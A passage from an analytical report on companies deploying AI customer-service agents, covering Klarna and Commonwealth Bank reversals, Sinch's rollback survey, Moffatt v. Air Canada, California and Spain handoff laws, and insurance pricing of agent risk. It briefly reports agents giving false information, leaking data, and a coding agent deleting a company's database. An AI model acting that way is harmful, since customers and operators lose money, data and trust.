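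In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that quality had fallen as a result. He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person, as Ivanova (2025) reported in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*. This is unusually direct evidence that cost pressure leads companies to automate too much, because it comes from an executive who had spent two years praising the project. But he gave no measure of quality, so outsiders can't tell how far it fell or how much customers lost.

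At the time, Klarna had hired only two freelance support agents and was testing letting people choose their own hours and work from anywhere in Sweden. It still didn't replace employees who left elsewhere in the company, and a spokesperson told Ivanova that "we're very much still AI-first".

Two technology sites describe the new arrangement differently. TechInformed reports that customers would start with the AI and could then escalate to a person. ITPro describes a choice between basic AI support and a premium service with human staff. If escalation is free, Klarna pays for a person to help each customer the assistant can't. If human help is a premium service, the customer may pay instead, and Klarna has less reason to improve the assistant.

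Klarna's use of AI kept growing in the same year as its supposed reversal. In November 2025, Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, up 22% from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). Some of the increase may reflect more customers asking questions.

In February 2026, Klarna reported that its headcount had fallen 49% since late 2022 while revenue had doubled, and credited AI for much of the change. But headcount is a poor guide to support staffing because freelancers may not count as employees. In its *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), Klarna again credited AI with helping to restrain costs, which rose 16% in a year while revenue rose 27%. Klarna made it easier to reach a person but didn't return to the way it worked before.

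### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In late July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new AI bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Members of the Finance Sector Union told the union that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer the phones. The union complained to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. Within weeks the bank cancelled the cuts and apologised, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*.

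Even if the bot did remove 2,000 calls a week, as the bank said, that reduction looks too small to justify cutting 45 jobs. If the 45 employees each worked 38 hours a week, they worked 1,710 hours in total, or 51 minutes for each call removed. If they spent only half that time on the phone, each call would still have to last about 26 minutes; at six minutes a call, 10 or 11 of them could handle all 2,000. The difference may be because the jobs included other work or the bank expected calls to keep falling.

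The bank's own staff had to do the extra work, and the bank had to pay for overtime, which made the mistake hard to ignore. By contrast, Meta took 44 days to discover its breach, where users bore the losses. The union also deserves some of the credit, because it had information from people answering the phones and could take it to a tribunal. Since the heavier workload and the union's challenge came at the same time, nobody can say whether the bank would have reversed as quickly without the challenge.

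Reversing the decision didn't undo all of its effects. Kathryn Sullivan, who had worked at the bank for 25 years and had helped test the chatbot's responses before losing her job, chose not to return.

Salesforce made a far larger cut. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that AI agents had let the company reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. A cut of that size would be a much better test of whether agents can replace people than cutting 45 jobs at a bank. But Salesforce also sells the agents, so it has a strong commercial reason not to publicise any rehiring, and a lack of such announcements would be weak evidence that the cut had worked.

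### Changes to staffing but not to permissions

Klarna's mistake came partly from trying to cut costs, and so did Commonwealth Bank's if it cut 45 jobs to save money. Klarna reversed course because quality fell, and the bank did so because of extra workload and labour pressure. Rising AI costs triggered neither reversal. If Gartner is right that AI will cost more than $3 per resolution by 2030, some companies may later return work to people simply to save money, which would not show whether their agents had been safe.

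Neither company is reported to have changed what its bot could do. Klarna hired a few people and promised customers access to them, and the Commonwealth Bank kept employees it had planned to dismiss. Taking over when a customer asks for help is also different from approving the bot's actions beforehand. These cases therefore show companies relying on AI for more work than it could do well, not giving it dangerous powers.

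Staffing still affects how well a company can supervise an agent, because employees have to answer escalations, approve large refunds and investigate odd account changes. If a company dismisses those employees as soon as its containment rate rises, it may keep the approval step but have too few people to do it carefully. The Commonwealth Bank's team leaders were answering calls themselves, which probably left them less time to check work done by employees or automated systems.

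### What Sinch asked

The only evidence of how common reversals are comes from surveys. The most widely reported is by Sinch, a Stockholm company that sells the systems businesses use to send messages and make calls. It surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers in 10 countries in January and February 2026. Sinch's *74% of enterprises have rolled back live AI customer communications agents* (2026), released in May, also reported that 98% were increasing their investment in AI communications.

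The survey in Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) asked whether a "governance failure" had ever led to the rollback or shutdown of a live AI agent.

| Answer | Share, rounded |
|---|---|
| Yes, because of a leak of personal or other data | 31% |
| Yes, because of a false statement by the agent or a risk to the brand | 21% |
| Yes, because the company couldn't audit what the agent had done | 17% |
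| Yes, for another governance reason | 6% |
| No | 23% |
| Don't know | 3% |

The 74% rollback rate covers only organisations that had deployed an agent. Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) reports that these made up 62% of the sample, so about 46% of all organisations surveyed had rolled back an agent.

The question also covers any agent a company has *ever* used, and large companies often have several. The average company in Sinch's survey used AI in 3.3 channels, such as email and web chat. If each channel had one agent and the agents failed independently, a company-level rate of 74% would mean that about a third of agents had been withdrawn at some point. If each company had ten agents, the share would be about one in eight. These figures are rough because agents at the same company probably share faults, but they show that the share of agents withdrawn can be much lower than the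 share of companies that withdrew one.

Sinch also didn't ask how serious the failure was, how long the rollback lasted, or whether the agent came back with narrower permissions. Software engineers often use "rollback" to mean returning to an earlier version, which may take minutes. A company that did this once after a strange reply would count the same as one that shut its agent down for good after exposing thousands of customers' records.

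However, the survey's wording leaves out some important reversals. Klarna kept its assistant running, and neither its poor service nor the Commonwealth Bank's overworked phone team is obviously a "governance failure". Both companies could have answered no, so the survey may overstate the number of serious agent failures and still miss cases where companies automated too much.

Sinch's *The real cost of governance failures* shows that the 35% of respondents who named a sharp increase in the load on human staff were answering a question about the effects of an interaction that fails for a technical reason, such as a slow response or lost context. Sinch uses this figure to support its description of what happens when an agent goes down and its work returns to employees, but the respondents weren't describing what happened after a rollback.

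### Differences between countries and industries

The rate was 83% in Asia-Pacific, 82% in Latin America, 70% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and 63% in North America. In France it was 90%. Among industries, it ranged from 66% in technology to 85% in professional services.

Sinch attributes the French figure to enforcement by CNIL, the country's data protection regulator. This is plausible, since a company that fears a fine has a reason to withdraw an agent early. But Sinch doesn't compare French companies with similar companies under weaker enforcement, and only 42% of French rollbacks involved personal data, which leaves the other 58% unexplained. Respondents in different countries may also have understood "rolled back" or "governance failure" differently.

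Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. About 184 respondents, 7.3% of the sample, were in France, and perhaps 115 of them worked at companies with live agents. With that many answers, a result of 90% would have a margin of error of five or six percentage points. The regional differences in what people reported could reflect how often agents fail, how often companies notice, or how readily executives admit it.

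### Why better guardrails went with more rollbacks

Guardrails are the rules and software meant to keep an agent from doing harm. Among organisations that described theirs as "fully mature", 81% had rolled back an agent, although one might expect companies with good guardrails to need fewer rollbacks.

Sinch's main explanation is that these companies have better monitoring and find failures that others miss. In *The rollback rate is the wrong metric*, published by Sinch, its employee Gunnar Grosch argues that organisations with no rollbacks probably fail just as often and "just haven't found out yet". He points out that ordinary monitoring records whether an agent replied, not whether the reply was true. In a poll Sinch ran on LinkedIn, half of respondents said they would take days or weeks to discover a failure, or would learn of it from a customer.

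Sinch's *The visibility gap that’s dividing leaders* (2026) offers some evidence that how much people see of their agents affects their answers about rollbacks. 78% of technical leaders reported a rollback, compared with 69% of leaders in areas such as finance and marketing. Sinch says the two groups worked at the same organisations, but its description of the method doesn't mention matching them, so some of the gap could come from differences between companies.

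The less flattering explanation is that the guardrails don't work very well. Sinch's chief product officer, Daniel Morris, argued this in the May announcement, saying that if governance were the fix, the most mature teams would roll back less. But later in the announcement he said their higher rate reflected "better monitoring and control, not weaker performance". If he is right about monitoring, the higher rate isn't evidence that governance fails to prevent faults.

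An invented example shows why. Suppose 95% of companies with ordinary guardrails have a serious fault, and 78% of those notice it and roll the agent back. Their rollback rate is 74%. Among companies with better guardrails, 85% have a serious fault, but better monitoring means that 95% of those notice it and roll back. Their rollback rate is 81%, even though fewer of them have a fault and the share with an undetected one is 4% instead of 21%. One could equally choose numbers in which guardrails prevent no faults and monitoring explains the whole increase.

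The difference may also have little to do with either, because companies with mature guardrails may run more agents and so have more chances for one to fail. Sinch found that in financial services, each step up in guardrail maturity doubled the likelihood that an organisation was at the most advanced stage of deployment. In the earlier calculation with one agent per channel, increasing the number of agents from 3.3 to just over four would raise the rollback rate from 74% to 81%, even if the agents and the monitoring stayed the same.

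Some companies may also have built their guardrails after a rollback. A company that has leaked customer data has a very good reason to improve its guardrails, and would then report both a past rollback and mature guardrails in the survey. This is hard to rule out because the figure counts companies that have "ever" rolled back an agent. That wording also undermines Sinch's claim that the rate doesn't fall with experience, because a company that rolled back one agent in 2024 will always be counted, however well its later agents work.

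The "fully mature" rating is also self-reported. In healthcare, 36% of top executives chose it, compared with 18% of directors and managers. At least one of these groups must be misjudging the guardrails, unless the two groups came from very different companies.

The monitoring explanation seems plausible, but the 81% figure doesn't establish it. Researchers could test it by planting the same harmless faults in agents at different companies and measuring how long each company takes to notice them. If monitoring explains the higher rate, companies with mature guardrails should find the faults sooner. If their guardrails also prevent harm, fewer of the faults should reach customers.

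### Sinch's interest in the answer

Sinch recruited respondents through an independent panel, which didn't select them by supplier, and published the question and the answers. That is better practice than in many vendor surveys. Sinch also acknowledges in *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026) that the business impact figures are respondents' own estimates.

Its conclusions are less independent. The North American edition of Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* says on its cover that the problem is readers' communications infrastructure, which Sinch sells. Sinch's *Infrastructure is where the race gets decided* (2026) calls satisfaction with that infrastructure the best predictor of "AI deployment success", but the statistic behind the claim is a correlation of 0.52 between satisfaction and *confidence* in deploying AI. By July, Sinch's *60% of executives are confident their AI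 programs are succeeding* (2026) had changed the wording from success to confidence.

The distinction matters because confidence was almost unrelated to rollbacks in Sinch's own results. Among respondents who felt somewhat or very confident, 75% had seen a rollback, compared with 74% overall. People who are pleased with a supplier may also be optimistic about AI, which could produce the correlation even if the supplier prevented no failures.

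Sinch's survey gives little direct support to the claim that companies automate mainly to save money. Only 16% named lower operating costs as their main aim, compared with 36% for customer satisfaction and 24% for revenue, according to ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service*. Cost may matter more than these figures suggest, because respondents could choose only one main aim, and people who run customer communications may prefer to give the more appealing reason. In healthcare, 34% of top executives expected AI to cut costs by more than half, but only 12% of the directors and managers who would have to deliver the cuts agreed.

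### Gartner's forecasts

ITPro's article on the Commonwealth Bank cites research from May 2025 in which half of companies intended to abandon plans to replace support staff with AI by 2027. The number appears to come from a Gartner forecast about organisations that had expected to cut their service staff substantially, not about all companies. A company could also drop such a plan without withdrawing its agent, and use its employees for harder cases, much as Klarna did.

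Gartner also predicted in 2026 that 40% of companies would "demote or decommission" autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance failures, according to IT Brew's *AI customer communications agents have a governance problem*. This prediction is more relevant to how much authority agents have, since demoting one presumably means giving it less autonomy. Gartner blames companies for applying the same rules to every agent, which leaves some with too much freedom and others with too little.

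Gartner forecasts that 40% of companies will demote or withdraw an agent by 2027, yet Sinch's survey found that 74% of companies with agents had already done so by early 2026. The two figures cover different kinds of agents and companies, but the gap also suggests that many of the rollbacks Sinch counted were brief or minor. Gartner's figure is a forecast, though, so it can't show what has already happened.

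### A correction or a premature launch?

Gartner analyst Greg Carlucci told the trade publication CX Dive that frequent rollbacks were almost a good sign, because companies were learning and wanted to get their agents right. He said that some problems appear only when real customers use an agent, and that companies may then need to adjust its data or the tools it can use. Little else in the coverage of the survey suggests that a rollback might involve narrower permissions.

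Carlucci is right that the ideal number of rollbacks isn't zero. Testing costs money, and customers go without the quick help the agent could give them while it continues. If an agent's early mistakes are small and easy to reverse, launching it and fixing what goes wrong can be the best choice for everyone.

But a company can correct its mistakes promptly and still launch too early. Suppose another month of testing would cost it $100,000 in delayed savings and reduce the chance of a rollback from 50% to 20%. If each rollback costs the company $200,000, the testing would save it an average of $60,000, which is less than the testing costs, so it launches at once. If the failure behind each rollback also costs customers $200,000, the testing would prevent an average of $120,000 in total losses and be worth doing. The company would withdraw the agent as soon as it found a fault, but judging by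 its own costs, it would still conclude that it had been right to launch early.

Competition can make an early launch more likely. In an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives that Ivanova describes, 64% said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood their value. The wish to save on staff is a separate pressure that can also encourage early launches. ITPro reports that 55% of UK technology leaders who had replaced staff with AI admitted acting too hastily.

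The 98% who are increasing their investment may have learned from minor mistakes, or they may have made serious ones that harmed other people. To know which, we would need to know the losses to customers as well as the company from each rollback, and whether the next agent failed less often.

The causes respondents gave are more informative than the total. About two in five organisations that had rolled back an agent blamed a data leak. Some may have caught the problem before a customer saw anything, but where private information did reach the wrong person, withdrawing the agent protected only later customers. Those rollbacks are better evidence that companies launched agents too early than that the market corrects itself in time. By contrast, a company can often replace a bot that gives clumsy answers before it does lasting harm.

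## Laws, rulings and insurance that change who pays for errors

A company that considers only its own costs when deciding whether to launch an AI agent early may decide differently if it also has to pay for its customers' losses. Courts can make it pay by awarding damages, and legislatures can penalise companies that leave customers dealing with a bot and unable to reach a person. Insurers also affect the decision through the losses they cover and the premiums they charge.

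### Moffatt v. Air Canada

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said they could not. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied in time, but the airline refused to pay.

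Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers didn't have to check one page against another.

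The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, a total of C$812.02. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy, so a company that submitted a well-drafted disclaimer might do better.

In an email to other legal academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. A commentary on Barry Sookman's blog, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), describes the ruling's principle as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

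### Can damages this small change behaviour?

If one in 20 customers misled in this way sued and won, the company would lose about C$41 per misled customer, or 6% of the harm. In the earlier review-cost example, a company stopped reviewing its agent's work once it paid for less than about 31% of the harm. For the company here to pay that share, about one in four misled customers would have to sue and win. If one in 20 did, and only one answer in 1,000 misled anyone, the company would expect to lose 4 cents per answer, which is too little to pay an employee to read each one.

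But a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to many people. If 1,000 customers relied on one false sentence, the same rate of claims would cost the company about C$41,000, while correcting the sentence might take minutes. Small awards can therefore be enough to make a company fix a known error, but not to make it keep a human reviewer.

In February 2023, a year before the ruling, an Air Canada employee admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The ruling may have made other companies more careful, but that is a guess.

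### California and Spain

Two new laws target companies that use bots to keep customers away from staff. California's governor signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces its text. Spain published Ley 10/2025 in its official gazette, BOE (2025), and companies have until 28 December 2026 to comply, according to the consultancy Management Solutions.

| | California | Spain |
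|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those with more than $500 million in annual US revenue | Providers of basic services such as energy, transport and post, plus other companies with at least 250 employees, sales above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million |
| Reaching a person | A "good faith effort" to connect the customer within 15 minutes, or to set an appointment within one business day | An answer in under three minutes, on average, for 95% of requests |
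| If the first person can't help | No right to a supervisor | Transfer to a supervisor or quality department, or contact from one the same working day |
| Deadline for an answer to the problem | None | Usually 15 working days, or five days for billing disputes |
| Checks and penalties | Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one | Penalties under general consumer law, and a yearly outside audit |
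| Applies from | 1 January 2027 | 28 December 2026 |

California's law also bans companies from passing off a chatbot as a human. It covers customers whose account address is in the state, but not services with a free option. It exempts hospitals, credit bureaus, and telecoms and water services that comply with certain state rules. Customers of some of these organizations can't easily switch, though other laws may protect them.

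A company can offer an appointment instead of meeting the 15-minute limit, so a customer with a frozen account might wait until the next business day. Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026), who wrote the bill, originally proposed requiring access to a person within five minutes. Under the final version, a company shows good faith by using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" intended to achieve compliance. Customers can't sue under the law themselves.

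The penalty depends heavily on what counts as one violation, which the statute doesn't define. In the earlier example, Bot A saved its company $8,000 a month by leaving 1,000 customers unserved. If all of them had asked for a person and each counted as a violation, the maximum penalty for one month would be almost $10 million. If the whole practice counted as one violation, the maximum would be $5,000, which is less than the company saved in a month.

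Spain's law does more to regulate what happens after a customer reaches someone. A company that rejects a complaint must give specific reasons. It can't close a case just because the deadline has passed, and it must prove that it followed the law. These duties would make it harder to profit from wrongly refusing refunds. However, banks and telecoms companies mainly follow their own sectors' rules, and the law's audit and penalty provisions don't apply to banks.

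### Why access rules may favour agents with more authority

A company that must let customers reach a person has more reason to build an agent that solves their problems. Each problem Bot A failed to solve cost the company an average of $6.55 in staff time, a figure kept down by customers who gave up before reaching anyone. If every customer reaches a person, the average rises to $8, so each extra problem the bot solves saves the company 22% more.

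The effect on refunds could be larger. Suppose the average refund is $20. Bot A also saves the company $3.64 per request in refunds that customers never collect, so letting it pay refunds is worth only $2.91 per request. If every customer can reach an employee who will pay, the company owes the same refunds whether or not the bot can pay them, and the permission is worth the full $8. The company could then tolerate almost three times as much in mistaken refunds before the permission lost it money.

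This would get honest customers their money faster. But the same calculation applies to replacing the email address on an account, where the account's owner bears part of the loss from a mistake. If a thief is the one chatting, the owner isn't there to ask for a person. Neither law requires a person to approve an agent's actions, so both could increase agents' autonomy without adding a check.

All of this is prediction, since neither law has taken effect, but suppliers have begun to prepare. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building the handoff into their products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations a human finishes. Zendesk introduced its current pricing rules in May, four months before the governor signed the bill, so the law may not be the reason for that change.

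Customers seem to want both a capable agent and the option to reach a person. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 consumers and business customers in February and March. It found that 87% thought companies using generative AI for service must offer that option, and 50% said the technology made their interactions easier. Of those who had used it, 58% had used it to complete a task on their behalf. The 87% figure doesn't measure how many would ask for a person, since respondents could call the option essential without intending to use it.

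A company may also have its own reasons to offer customers a way out of a chatbot. In another release, Gartner (2026) reported that only 27% of customers would try a chatbot again after a bad experience, and warned against "containment traps". If customers behave as they said they would, trapping them now will make it harder to automate their later requests.

### Costs, queues and staff who can't help

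Opponents argue that such rules will be expensive and could make service worse. CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, led a coalition that objected that an early version was too broad and seemed to cover even free services. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called the bill's five-minute deadline too rigid. The final law addresses much of this criticism by extending the deadline, allowing appointments and excluding services with a free option.

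Staff could still have much more work. Staff at Bot A's company handled 4,500 contacts a month, including call-backs. If everyone whose problem the bot couldn't solve reached a person, that would rise to 5,500. If one in ten of the customers the bot could have helped also asked for a person, it would rise to 5,950, or 32% more than before. Unless the company hired more people or improved the bot, everyone would wait longer, including those with urgent problems.

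Many callers might hang up before the bill's 15-minute limit, so a company could comply without ever connecting them to a person. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), an analysis of the bill, cites a company's survey of 594 consumers. Most preferred a short wait for a person to immediate help from an AI assistant, but only about 13% of respondents said they would wait 11 minutes or more. Spain's three-minute standard is closer to what people say they will tolerate, but it requires more staff at busy times.

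The same analysis quotes Internet Works, an industry group, arguing that time limits push staff to put speed ahead of solving the problem. The group has an interest in weaker rules, but the history of handle-time targets supports its concern. California's law limits waiting times but doesn't set a standard for how many problems staff solve, so a company could comply by hurrying customers off the phone.

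A company could also comply by hiring people who have no power to resolve complaints. California defines a customer service agent as a person who provides direct service or support, and doesn't require that person to be able to pay a refund or correct an account. A customer might get past the bot in ten minutes and then hear an employee repeat the same policy. In Dukes and Zhu's model, a company profits from this arrangement.

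Spain's right to a supervisor makes this harder, and its law requires the service as a whole to let customers obtain refunds they are legally due. But the supervisor may also lack authority. A regulator could test for this by comparing how often the bot, the first employee and the supervisor solve similar problems. If the employee solves no more of them than the bot, being transferred to that employee does little for the customer.

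### What insurers exclude and offer

Liability deters companies less if an insurer pays, but insurers have begun to exclude losses involving AI. Insurers were preparing such exclusions in August, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). By November, the exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and through errors and omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

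Cyber insurance coverage is also uncertain. BNN Bloomberg's *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) reports that companies are trying to work out whether an autonomous AI system fits a policy's definition of an attacker, and who is liable for what it does. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database used access it already had, so a policy that pays only for outside attacks might not have covered the loss. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new exclusions.

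In principle, an exclusion should make a company more careful, but only if the people who set an agent's permissions know about it. Lucas reports that most insurance brokers' clients haven't checked their cover. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company supplies evidence to insurers, says that most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies. If a company learns of the exclusion only after a claim fails, the exclusion can't have prompted it to add checks. If the company then can't afford to compensate its customers, the exclusion has moved the loss to them.

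Some insurers may instead sell coverage together with supervision. Harbor, a San Francisco startup, has raised $10 million and plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad actions and bear the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Harbor would then have a reason to block dangerous actions that its client would rather allow, but only when Harbor would have to pay for the resulting losses.

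### Pricing an agent's risk from its actions

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* proposes setting premiums for such insurance job by job. Xu and colleagues would base each premium on the record of the agent's actions and the customer's exposed assets, because the same agent can be harmless at one company and very dangerous at another.

The method first scores how hard each action is to undo. Reading scores 0, sending an outside message 0.8, a completed payment 0.9 and a permanent deletion 1. It then multiplies this score by a combined score for other factors, such as how much the action could affect and how clearly someone could use the logs to trace a loss to the agent. It uses the results to estimate the chance that the whole job fails.

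In one example, an agent repairs a company's date-handling software and then changes its live database without a trial run. Of its ten actions, the database change creates nearly all the risk. The method puts the chance of failure at 22.1% and the possible loss at $29,200, so the expected loss is $6,453. The premium adds a charge for very bad outcomes, based on an average loss of about $18,327 in the worst 5% of cases:

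premium = 1.05 × $6,453 + 0.3 × $18,327 + $50 ≈ $12,324

In the paper's profile of a software company, a review costs $80, so having a person check the database change would be worthwhile even if it removed only 2% of the expected loss. A manager could use a premium calculated this way to see which permission is expensive and how much an approver would save.

Xu and colleagues also applied different checks to records of 1,000 real coding jobs and estimated the losses.

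| Check | Jobs reviewed | Average loss in the worst 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | About $11,000 |
| Review every deletion, database action or payment | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| Review when the expected saving exceeds the cost | 18.8% | $3,069 |
| Follow a panel of AI reviewers | 51.3% | About $3,100 |

The third method cut the worst losses by 72% while reviewing fewer jobs than the alternatives. Better pricing without any checks left these losses unchanged, because a premium only changes who pays for them.

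In a separate simulation of 25,000 jobs, the average pricing error was $17,700 with one price per product and $569 with the new method. The single price overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per job, which could drive them away and leave the insurer with the riskiest ones.

These results show that the method is consistent with its own assumptions, but not that it can predict real claims. In the simulation, Xu and colleagues generated the agents' actions from a hidden chance of failure, then tested how well their method recovered it. The coding records were real, but the researchers calculated the dollar losses using rules they wrote. Reviewers accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which supports the rules' logic more than the dollar amounts. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no history of insurance claims for AI agents yet, and they limit the method to agents with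 a defined job and restricted permissions.

A support agent that can only look up orders and pay small refunds would fit that limit. But even an accurate premium wouldn't account for refunds the agent wrongly refused if the customers never made a claim.
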